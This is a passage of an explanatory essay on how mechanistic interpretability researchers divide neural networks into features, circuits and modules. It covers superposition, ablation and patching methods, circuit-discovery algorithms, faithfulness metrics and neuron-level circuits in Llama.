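# How to individuate circuits, features and modules in neural networks

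## What is being divided, and what counts as a part

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose the function's layout and the training procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not choose the intermediate steps that the trained network computes, and they usually do not know what those steps are. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to identify them, often by reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal.

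Researchers mostly describe the parts of a neural network as features, circuits and modules, but they have no agreed way to individuate any of them. To individuate a part is to say what belongs to it and when two descriptions pick out the same part. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists three of the field's working assumptions: that activations encode variables, called features; that successive layers combine features in structured circuits; and that the circuits together carry out algorithms a person could follow. Each assumption presupposes some way of telling one feature or circuit from another.

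### One pass through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Suppose one receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and continues it with "Italy". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. A stack of layers, each with two blocks, then updates the vector at each token position.

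The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For position i, a head computes a weighting a(i,j) for every position j up to and including i, and these weightings sum to 1. The head's output is the sum of a(i,j) · x(j) · W over these positions, where x(j) is the vector at position j and W is a matrix learned in training. A head at the final token, "in", might put most of its weighting on "Colosseum", which would bring information about the building to the position where the model predicts the next word.

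The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the resulting number, and the block's output is the sum of these products across its neurons.

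Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running sum has the name *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer in these terms, and most later work follows them. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the consequence:

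logit of "Italy" = (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs) · u

Here u is the unembedding matrix's column for "Italy". The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block uses it.

A sum can be divided into its terms, each of which makes its own contribution to the logit. The terms are not independent, however, because a head in a later layer reads what earlier heads have added. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a simplified model of two layers, each with one head that only multiplies its input by a matrix, A in the first layer and B in the second. Multiplying out gives xU + xAU + xBU + xABU, where x is the embedding and U the unembedding matrix. Each of the four terms is a path from input to output, and the path through both A and B belongs to neither head alone. Even this simple model can therefore be divided in more than one way, by head or by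 path.

A network's weights are fixed after training, while its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, change with each prompt. One can look for parts in either. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has concentrated on activations, even though the weights and nonlinear functions together carry out the computation.

### Why the obvious parts came under doubt

Neurons seem a natural place to start because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so the architecture already divides the network into neurons. Early studies of image classifiers also found neurons that seemed to stand for "red" or "vertical edge". But researchers kept finding *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active both for pictures of cats and for pictures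 of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition to the definition. The neuron's activation must be large for two distinct concepts, and changing it must affect the model's behaviour with respect to both. Attention heads can also be polysemantic, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n.

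Bereska and Gavves present a toy model from Elhage and colleagues (2022) that shows how this can work. The input x is a list of features, each of them usually zero. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then reconstructs the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. As the features become rarer, the network represents more of them in a vector of the same length.

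Five features can be represented in two dimensions by five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When only feature 1 is on, the readings along the arrows are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far ones. A bias b of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' readings and ReLU removes the negative ones, leaving only feature 1 on, at 0.69. Slightly longer arrows would restore it to 1. When features 1 and 3 are on together, the same bias and ReLU reduce both to zero, while feature 2, which is off, comes out at 0.31. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together.

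If large models work like this, a list of their neurons is not a list of their features, and each neuron helps represent many features. But Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has enough of them to give every feature its own. Bereska and Gavves add that features may be orthogonal to one another without lining up with the neurons, or that noise during training may spread one feature redundantly over several neurons.

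### Feature, circuit, module

As researchers moved away from treating neurons as the basic parts, the word *feature* came to have several meanings. Some still use it for a single neuron. More often it means a direction in activation space, on the view that an activation vector is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength on the current input. Researchers don't know these directions in advance, so they train a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to find a dictionary of them. "Feature" then often means an entry in that dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues note that many now call a dictionary entry a *latent* because "feature" is so ambiguous. In circuit diagrams, a feature may be a node.

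All of these are inside the network, but "feature" can also mean a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two senses using a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle*, the internal item that represents something, and the *content*, what it represents. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes the pattern in the input, the vector that encodes it, and the number that measures how strongly it is present. For the Colosseum prompt, these might be the property of mentioning an Italian landmark, a fixed direction in the residual stream, and a strength of 4.2 along that direction.

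Formal definitions of a feature differ in substance. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors, or alternatively as whatever would get its own neuron in a network with neurons to spare. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of a representation as a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question.

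A direction for "Italian city" might be a mixture of one pattern for Rome and another for Milan, which never occur at the same token. It would then fail the test of irreducibility. It would pass Barez and colleagues' test if it predicts and steers talk of Italian cities, and Joshi and colleagues would count it as a feature regardless. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts this disagreement with deep learning theory, which defines feature learning exactly, as change during training in a certain function of the network's gradients. However, that definition is of little help in interpreting the network.

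A *circuit* is a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of some nodes and the edges along which information passes between them. Beyond that, definitions differ. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives two, features linked by weights and the minimal subgraph responsible for a task. Only the second requires someone to name a task before the circuit has a boundary. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers look for over a dataset of prompts, from circuits for a query, which trace one output on one prompt. Ferrando and colleagues use the word in another established sense, for two products of weight matrices inside a single attention head, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it writes.

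*Module* can refer to a part of the architecture, as when Barez and colleagues call a layer's whole set of attention heads its attention module. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the word in a functional sense, writing that the field aims to describe the "functional modules" behind a model's behaviour. In a structural sense, a module is a group of units that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. Some researchers train networks to be modular in this structural sense, for instance by assigning each neuron a position in space and encouraging short connections. Structural modules need not match functional ones, because a tightly connected group may serve several purposes and one purpose may depend on units scattered over many layers.

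### Testing whether a part matters

The standard test is to change an activation and see how the output changes. Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the location of the Colosseum to the end of the prompt. She records the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "France", then reruns the prompt with the head's output replaced. *Zero ablation* replaces it with a vector of zeros, *mean ablation* with the head's average output over many prompts, such as prompts about landmarks in different countries, and *resampling ablation* with the head's output on one other prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the difference between the two logits collapses, the head mattered to the model's preference for "Italy" over "France".

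Copying an activation from one run into another is called *activation patching*, and resampling ablation is a case of it. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which copying an MLP block's output from a different input flips the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". A researcher can also copy in the other direction, inserting the head's output from the Colosseum prompt into the Eiffel Tower run and checking whether "Italy" appears. This tests whether the Colosseum activation is enough to bring the answer back, whereas putting another prompt's activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the answer depends on what the head normally supplies there.

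Both the measure and the replacement affect which parts a researcher finds. A second head might do nothing except raise the logits of all country names by the same amount. Removing it would not change the gap between the logits for "Italy" and "France", so a researcher measuring that gap would miss the head. If the researcher measures the probability of "Italy" instead, zero ablation lowers it, because words that are not country names become more likely, and the head appears important. Mean and resampling ablation hardly change that probability, because the head's output is much the same on every landmark prompt, so the head appears unimportant. Zero ablation can also push the network into states that no real input produces. Later components sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which makes a head that normally contributes to the output appear dispensable. Researchers judge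 circuits by faithfulness scores, which they get by applying the same operations to everything outside a proposed circuit.

### Three questions in one word

The most familiar question about individuation is where a circuit's boundary lies. For example, does the attention head that promotes country names belong to the circuit for locating the Colosseum, or is it a general-purpose component that the circuit happens to use?

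Another question is when two components, found in the same network or in different ones, count as the same part. Within one network, the question arises when two prompts yield overlapping circuits or two dictionaries contain similar directions. For different networks, Bereska and Gavves distinguish a strong claim, that the same core features and circuits arise in all models with similar training, from a weak one, that models converge on analogous solutions whose features and circuits may differ. They report that experiments on small networks trained on group composition, a task from algebra, support only the weak claim. If that holds generally, whether two models share a part depends on how abstractly the part is described.

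The remaining question is whether the divisions exist in the network itself or the investigator imposes them. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which suggests that it has natural divisions. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition and see no good reason to accept it, because biologists study organs, cells and molecules in the same animal without having to decide which of these are its real parts. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two standards for an explanation: it may describe what is really there, or it may only serve for prediction and control. They think much interpretability research claims to meet the first, more demanding standard on evidence that supports only the second.

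*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the field's various objects of explanation as descriptions at different scales, which need not exclude one another. These descriptions still draw different boundaries, and there are five views on what determines the parts. First, a chosen behaviour may determine them, so that a circuit is whatever the network needs to produce that behaviour. Second, the architecture may determine them, so that the parts are the neurons and attention heads that the design already separates. Third, the parts may be directions in activation space that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder learns from the network's activations on many inputs. Fourth, they may be components of the weights that add up to the whole network, with only a few needed for any single input. Fifth, no division may be correct in itself, in which case the right parts are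 those that suit the purpose of the explanation.

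## A circuit as whatever a chosen behaviour needs

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 edges when drawn as a graph of attention heads and MLP blocks, because almost every component can read what the earlier ones have added to the residual stream. Nothing in the wiring marks off one group of these edges as a unit. Researchers who define circuits by behaviour instead set the boundary by choosing something the model does, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and looking for the smallest subgraph that still does it when they ablate everything else.

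This definition works however the network spreads out its computation, because it does not require a head or neuron to mean anything on its own, or the members of a circuit to lie close together. Physiologists similarly count the teeth, stomach and pancreas as one digestive system because digestion depends on all of them, though they are neither alike nor adjacent. The definition also makes membership testable, since two researchers who disagree about a head can remove it and see how the score changes. It also keeps the work manageable by limiting it to a chosen behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers had explained some small models on all their training inputs but considered this intractable for language models.

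### From a behaviour to a subgraph

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. To find out how, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) collected many such sentences and scored the model by the probability it gave to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gave to other numbers. Conmy and colleagues use this study as their example.

The researcher then chooses a graph. Its nodes can be whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or a separate copy of each head for each token position. An edge runs from a node to any later node that receives its output, including nodes several layers later.

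Each sentence also needs an altered partner (often called a corrupted or counterfactual input) that lacks the information of interest. Here the partner had a starting year ending in 01, which rules out almost no completions. To remove one edge, the researcher applies resampling ablation to that edge alone. The receiving node gets the sender's activation from the partner sentence, while every other node still gets the original activation.

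Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, tests the edges one at a time, working back from the output. It removes an edge and compares the output probabilities with the full model's using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. ACDC leaves the edge out if removing it increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, and otherwise restores it. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

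ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward run. Barez and colleagues give its estimate for one edge as

score ≈ (∂m/∂h) · (h_clean − h_altered)

where h is the activation that passes along the edge and m is the measure of the behaviour. If h differs by 2 between the two inputs and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of h, the edge gets a score of 0.6. The estimate relies on the slope at a single point, so it can come out near zero for an important edge if m happens to be flat there and steep further on. EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the altered input and the clean one.

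Other methods learn the circuit by gradient descent. They give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of its clean and altered activations. They train these values to keep the output close to the full model's, with a penalty on the number of edges left on, and then round each value to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applied this to a model with 13 billion parameters, using 32 high-end graphics processors, and reports that circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges. According to Barez and colleagues, learned masks usually give sparser circuits than the other methods, but the result varies with chance and with training settings such as the learning rate.

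Whatever the method, researchers have to decide how many edges to keep. A stricter threshold leaves a smaller circuit that copies the model less closely.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m(M) be the full model's average score, m(C) the score of the circuit with everything else ablated, m(R) the score of the rest with the circuit ablated, and m(∅) the score with everything ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, evaluate circuits by two ratios:

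faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the score is a difference between two logits. The score is 4.0 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for the rest of the model alone. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4.0 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4.0 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model alone scores no better than the fully ablated model.

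The two ratios need not add up to 1. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with only one copy has a faithfulness of 1. But the rest of the model still scores 4.0 without the circuit, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, the same as for a circuit that contributes nothing.

The whole network trivially scores 1 and 0, so the definition also needs *minimality*, which means that a circuit contains nothing superfluous. The simplest check is to remove each edge or node and see whether the score changes. This check fails when a circuit contains both copies of a mechanism, because removing a piece of either copy leaves the score unchanged.

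### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the best-known circuit of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Their score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. Working back from the output, they replaced an attention head's contribution along selected paths with its activation from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The resulting circuit had 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

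The computation begins at the second "John". *Duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and signal that the name has already occurred. *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* produce the same signal in two steps. A previous token head writes information about "John" at the position just after the first "John", and an induction head at the second "John" reads it. *S-inhibition heads* carry the signal to the final word, "to", where it makes the *name mover heads* attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it, raising its logit. *Negative name mover heads* lower the same logit, which may keep the model from being confidently wrong. *Backup name mover heads* do the copying only after a researcher has ablated the regular name movers.

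To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages over sentences with three different names. The circuit's score came within 0.46 of the full model's, reaching 87% of it. Their completeness test, which was stricter than the ratio above, required that removing any subset of the circuit's heads have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. The circuit did well on random subsets and on entire groups, but a search for bad cases found subsets for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09. Their minimality test allowed for redundancy by first removing other heads, chosen to make the head being tested matter. Removing any head then changed the score by at least 1% of the original value, though for some heads the change was little more than that.

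A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so on faithfulness alone it would have been the better answer. Only the tests with heads removed showed how much it left out. The choice of criteria therefore determined whether those two groups of heads counted as part of the circuit.

The choice of graph also mattered. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running normally, even though the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer. So the circuit consists of 26 heads only if we decide beforehand to look for heads.

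In its favour, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model wrongly preferred "John" from less than 1% to 23%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

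### Matching an algorithm as well as an output

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* warns that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer. *Causal abstraction*, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, sets a higher standard. The researcher writes an algorithm with named intermediate variables and proposes which activations in the network carry each variable. The researcher then tests the proposal with an *interchange intervention*, which uses activation patching to replace a variable's activations with those from another input. The network's output should match what the algorithm gives when that variable takes its value from the other input.

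Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm starts by adding the first two. For 1 + 2 + 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For 4 + 5 + 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the answer is 15. To test whether a certain activation carries the intermediate sum, we can run the model on the first problem but replace that activation with its value from the second. If it does carry the intermediate sum, the model will answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is correct for neither problem. An answer of 6 would suggest that the activation makes no difference, and an answer of 15 would suggest that it carries the whole total.

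Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the duplicate token and induction heads, which might pass on either the repeated name or its position. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position signal differed, the score fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with another name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Ablation alone would have shown that the heads matter, but not which signal they pass on.

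Alongside interchange interventions, Barez and colleagues describe *causal scrubbing*, in which the researcher instead swaps activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should stay the same.

Under causal abstraction, two subgraphs count as the same circuit if they implement the same algorithm. They can therefore be the same circuit even if they share no edges, and different circuits even if their outputs are identical. But researchers have to propose the algorithm, and a coarse one is easy to match. For example, an algorithm whose only variable is the final answer fits every model that answers correctly.

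### How far the boundary moves

Naming a behaviour does not settle how to test for it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six further decisions:

- how finely to divide the graph;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- at which token positions to intervene;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in an altered one;
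- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

When they rescored the indirect-object circuit, the score changed from the original 87% depending on how they did the ablation. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it. The variant closest to Wang and colleagues' specification ablated single edges at particular token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Scores tended to be lower with resampling ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than at particular ones. Scores also varied so much between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences.

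Some of these choices change the question being asked. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. ACDC and two other discovery algorithms recovered the reference circuit perfectly when their ablation method matched the one it assumed. They had seemed to miss part of it only because they used resampling while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation.

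A defender of behavioural circuits can accept all this. Once the dataset, altered inputs, replacement values and score are fixed, whether a subgraph passes is a matter of fact, even if more than one does. Finding a different circuit under zero ablation then answers a different question. The other sensitivities that Miller and colleagues found are harder to defend, because they come from choices that nobody would call part of the behaviour. The circuit's score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean activations. It also rose when they computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those, instead of dividing one average by the other.

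The choice between nodes and edges affects how much a test can establish. Suppose a circuit includes head A only because of its edge to head B. A node-level test leaves A connected to everything that reads it, so the circuit may pass because of connections it does not contain. An edge-level test keeps only the edge from A to B. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared the two on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as W X Y Z and later W X Y, and must continue with Z. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and circuits found on tokens of varying frequency. Keeping all outgoing edges of the selected nodes raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

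Miller and colleagues had found the opposite for the indirect-object circuit, which scored higher when they ablated edges than when they ablated nodes. Both findings can be true, because an extra edge may push the model away from the right answer, as the negative name movers' edges do, and keeping it then lowers the score. The node-level test is still weaker, since it keeps connections that the circuit is supposed to do without.

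Node overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-built indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of zero. The equivalent circuit for the year-prediction task reached 51%. On a third task, subject-verb agreement, an EAP circuit failed, probably because it lacked one crucial edge from the input to the first MLP block.

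Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. A circuit passes the *equivalence* test if it and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. It passes the *independence* test if, once it is removed, the score of the remaining model is unrelated to the full model's score. It passes the *minimality* test if removing an edge from it changes the score more than removing an edge from a randomly added path usually does.

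| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (the task with the years) | fail | fail | fail |

Only the two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test; the induction and docstring circuits came from smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits matched the model better than random subgraphs 90% of the model's size. The hand-drawn circuits included much of what the tasks depended on, but they also included edges that made little difference and left out some relevant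 information.

### What a common benchmark settles

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that addresses this variability by fixing many of the choices. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each prompt has a fixed set of altered versions, because the alteration largely defines the task. If the altered version replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random name.

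To keep the threshold from deciding the comparison, Mueller and colleagues test each discovery method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They also separate two aims that earlier work had combined under the name of faithfulness. Let f(k) be the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges. Then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that are good at the task. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far they depart from the full model in either direction, with 0 as the best value. A circuit without the negative name movers might have a faithfulness of 1.3. For CPR this is better than 1, while for CMD it is an error of 0.3.

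Methods based on gradient estimates or learned masks did best. Arora and colleagues have since reported that RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it scores components, beats the other attribution methods on the benchmark. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to implement a known indirect-object circuit, so researchers can check a method's ranking of edges against that circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a best score of 0.81 on this model. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one scored 0.44.

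A separate track of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the activations that carry a given causal variable. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best, while the latents of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search uses examples to learn where a named variable lies in the activations. One team in the shared task improved on it with nonlinear mappings. These methods start from a variable the researcher has named, so their success is evidence that the network carries that variable, but much weaker evidence that there is no better way to divide the network.

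Three teams entered eight circuit methods in the shared task. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another recalculated each edge's score on resampled data and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. With this filter and some changes to how it selected edges, the team got a CMD of 0.04 or less on the indirect-object task in all four models. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary EAP.

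The averaging method achieved a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. No single set of circuits can have both values, because an average faithfulness of 2.43 implies an average distance of at least 1.43 from the full model. The method must therefore have returned different circuits for the two measures. Even with the model, dataset and altered inputs fixed, the circuit's boundary depends on whether the researcher wants the parts that help GPT-2 small get the name right or all the parts that affect its answer.

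## Neurons and attention heads as the natural parts

After choosing a behaviour, a researcher still has to decide what the nodes of the circuit should be. The simplest choice is the units that the architecture already separates, its neurons and attention heads. Their contributions, plus any fixed bias terms, sum to exactly what the blocks add to the residual stream.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, only approximates the original activation vector as a sum of learned directions. The error term still affects later layers, but nobody knows what it represents. If a circuit works only when it includes the error term, part of the behaviour remains unexplained. An SAE is also a second network that must be trained, and applying one throughout a model's training takes further computation, as Arora and colleagues note. Neurons need no second network, and they have an obvious criterion of identity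 within a single model, since everyone who looks up neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the same part. The criterion does not carry over to other models, where neuron 8079 may do something else or not exist.

### Why MLP activations are different from MLP outputs

These advantages would matter little if features did not tend to line up with neurons. One reason to expect that they do is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose weighted sums are 3 and −1. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees clockwise, the same point has coordinates (2.83, 1.41). Both are positive, so applying ReLU along these axes leaves the point where it was, at (3, −1) in the original coordinates. The result therefore depends on which axes the function acts along.

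ReLU gives a feature its own threshold only if the feature lies along a single neuron's axis rather than being spread over many neurons. When a feature on a neuron's axis is absent, ReLU sets any weak negative value to zero. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture favours in this way a *privileged basis*.

The MLP block multiplies its activations by another matrix, the down-projection, which mixes them into a vector of the same length as the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on the coordinates of this output one by one. Normalisation aside, we could rotate the coordinates and adjust the model's other matrices to compensate, and the model would make the same predictions. There is thus no special reason for any single coordinate to be meaningful, although training can still favour some axes of the residual stream.

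Similar reasoning supports treating attention heads as units, but not the coordinates inside them. Each head applies its own nonlinear function, a softmax, to its attention scores, so mixing the attention weights of two heads would change what the model computes. The information that a head copies passes only through matrices, so we can rotate its coordinates freely. Some computations, however, are spread over several heads.

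None of this guarantees that features line up with neurons, because a layer can still hold features in superposition. Answering the question requires evidence from trained models.

### Neuron circuits in Llama

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents put neurons at a disadvantage by treating the coordinates of the MLP output as the neurons. They repeated the comparison on subject-verb agreement, using MLP activations in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example, and "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The score was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

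For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-ranked nodes, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. The SAE latents came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs with eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. The error term could also be included in the circuit if it ranked high enough.

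Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs with similar scores. Using activations removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE latents. The remaining gap depended on how the researchers ranked the nodes. They first used integrated gradients, which averages slopes and is also used in EAP-IG, then switched to RelP, whose linear approximations need only one backward pass.

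Llama's neurons use the function SiLU(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with x. The curve is flat near x = −1.28, so the ordinary gradient there is zero, which suggests that the input has no effect even though the output is −0.28. RelP freezes σ(x) at its current value of 0.22, so the slope becomes 0.22 and multiplying it by the input gives the full output of −0.28. RelP also freezes the attention weightings and the factor by which normalisation divides the residual stream.

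RelP has another rule for products. A neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers, one of which has passed through SiLU. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the activation is 6, and a gradient method assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. RelP halves each share so that the total is 6. With these rules, the attribution scores in each layer add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues use the linear steps only for ranking and test the resulting circuits on the original model.

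With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved circuits of SAE latents only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream. Neuron circuits were also smaller than the alternatives when the ranking used no altered sentences, which matters for behaviours that have no natural altered version.

A circuit of 200 neurons is small by node count but not by edge count. When Arora and colleagues also pruned edges, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read one by one.

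Arora and colleagues also looked for recognisable steps of reasoning, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLP blocks with learned latents, to study this task in another model, and had found groups of latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Arora and colleagues used RelP to pick out 257 neurons for the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

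They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed as the group's label predicted. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", or five of the six. Turning down just neuron 8079 in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron takes part in the step from a state to its capital.

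The evidence for the groups is weaker, because people selected 23 neurons out of 257 after seeing their descriptions. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. Neither neuron represents Dallas by itself, so the part labeled "Dallas" is the group. The architecture does not determine which neurons belong together. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for principled ways of clustering them.

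### Whether a neuron has one meaning

An experiment that identifies a small circuit for verb agreement measures only each neuron's effect on verb agreement, so a neuron in the circuit may do unrelated work on other text. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues more broadly that most neurons in modern language models have one central meaning, and that researchers mistook neurons with an unfamiliar meaning for neurons with several meanings.

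His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. This reading can be tested on other images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If the neuron simply combined cats and cars, we would not expect it to respond to pool tables.

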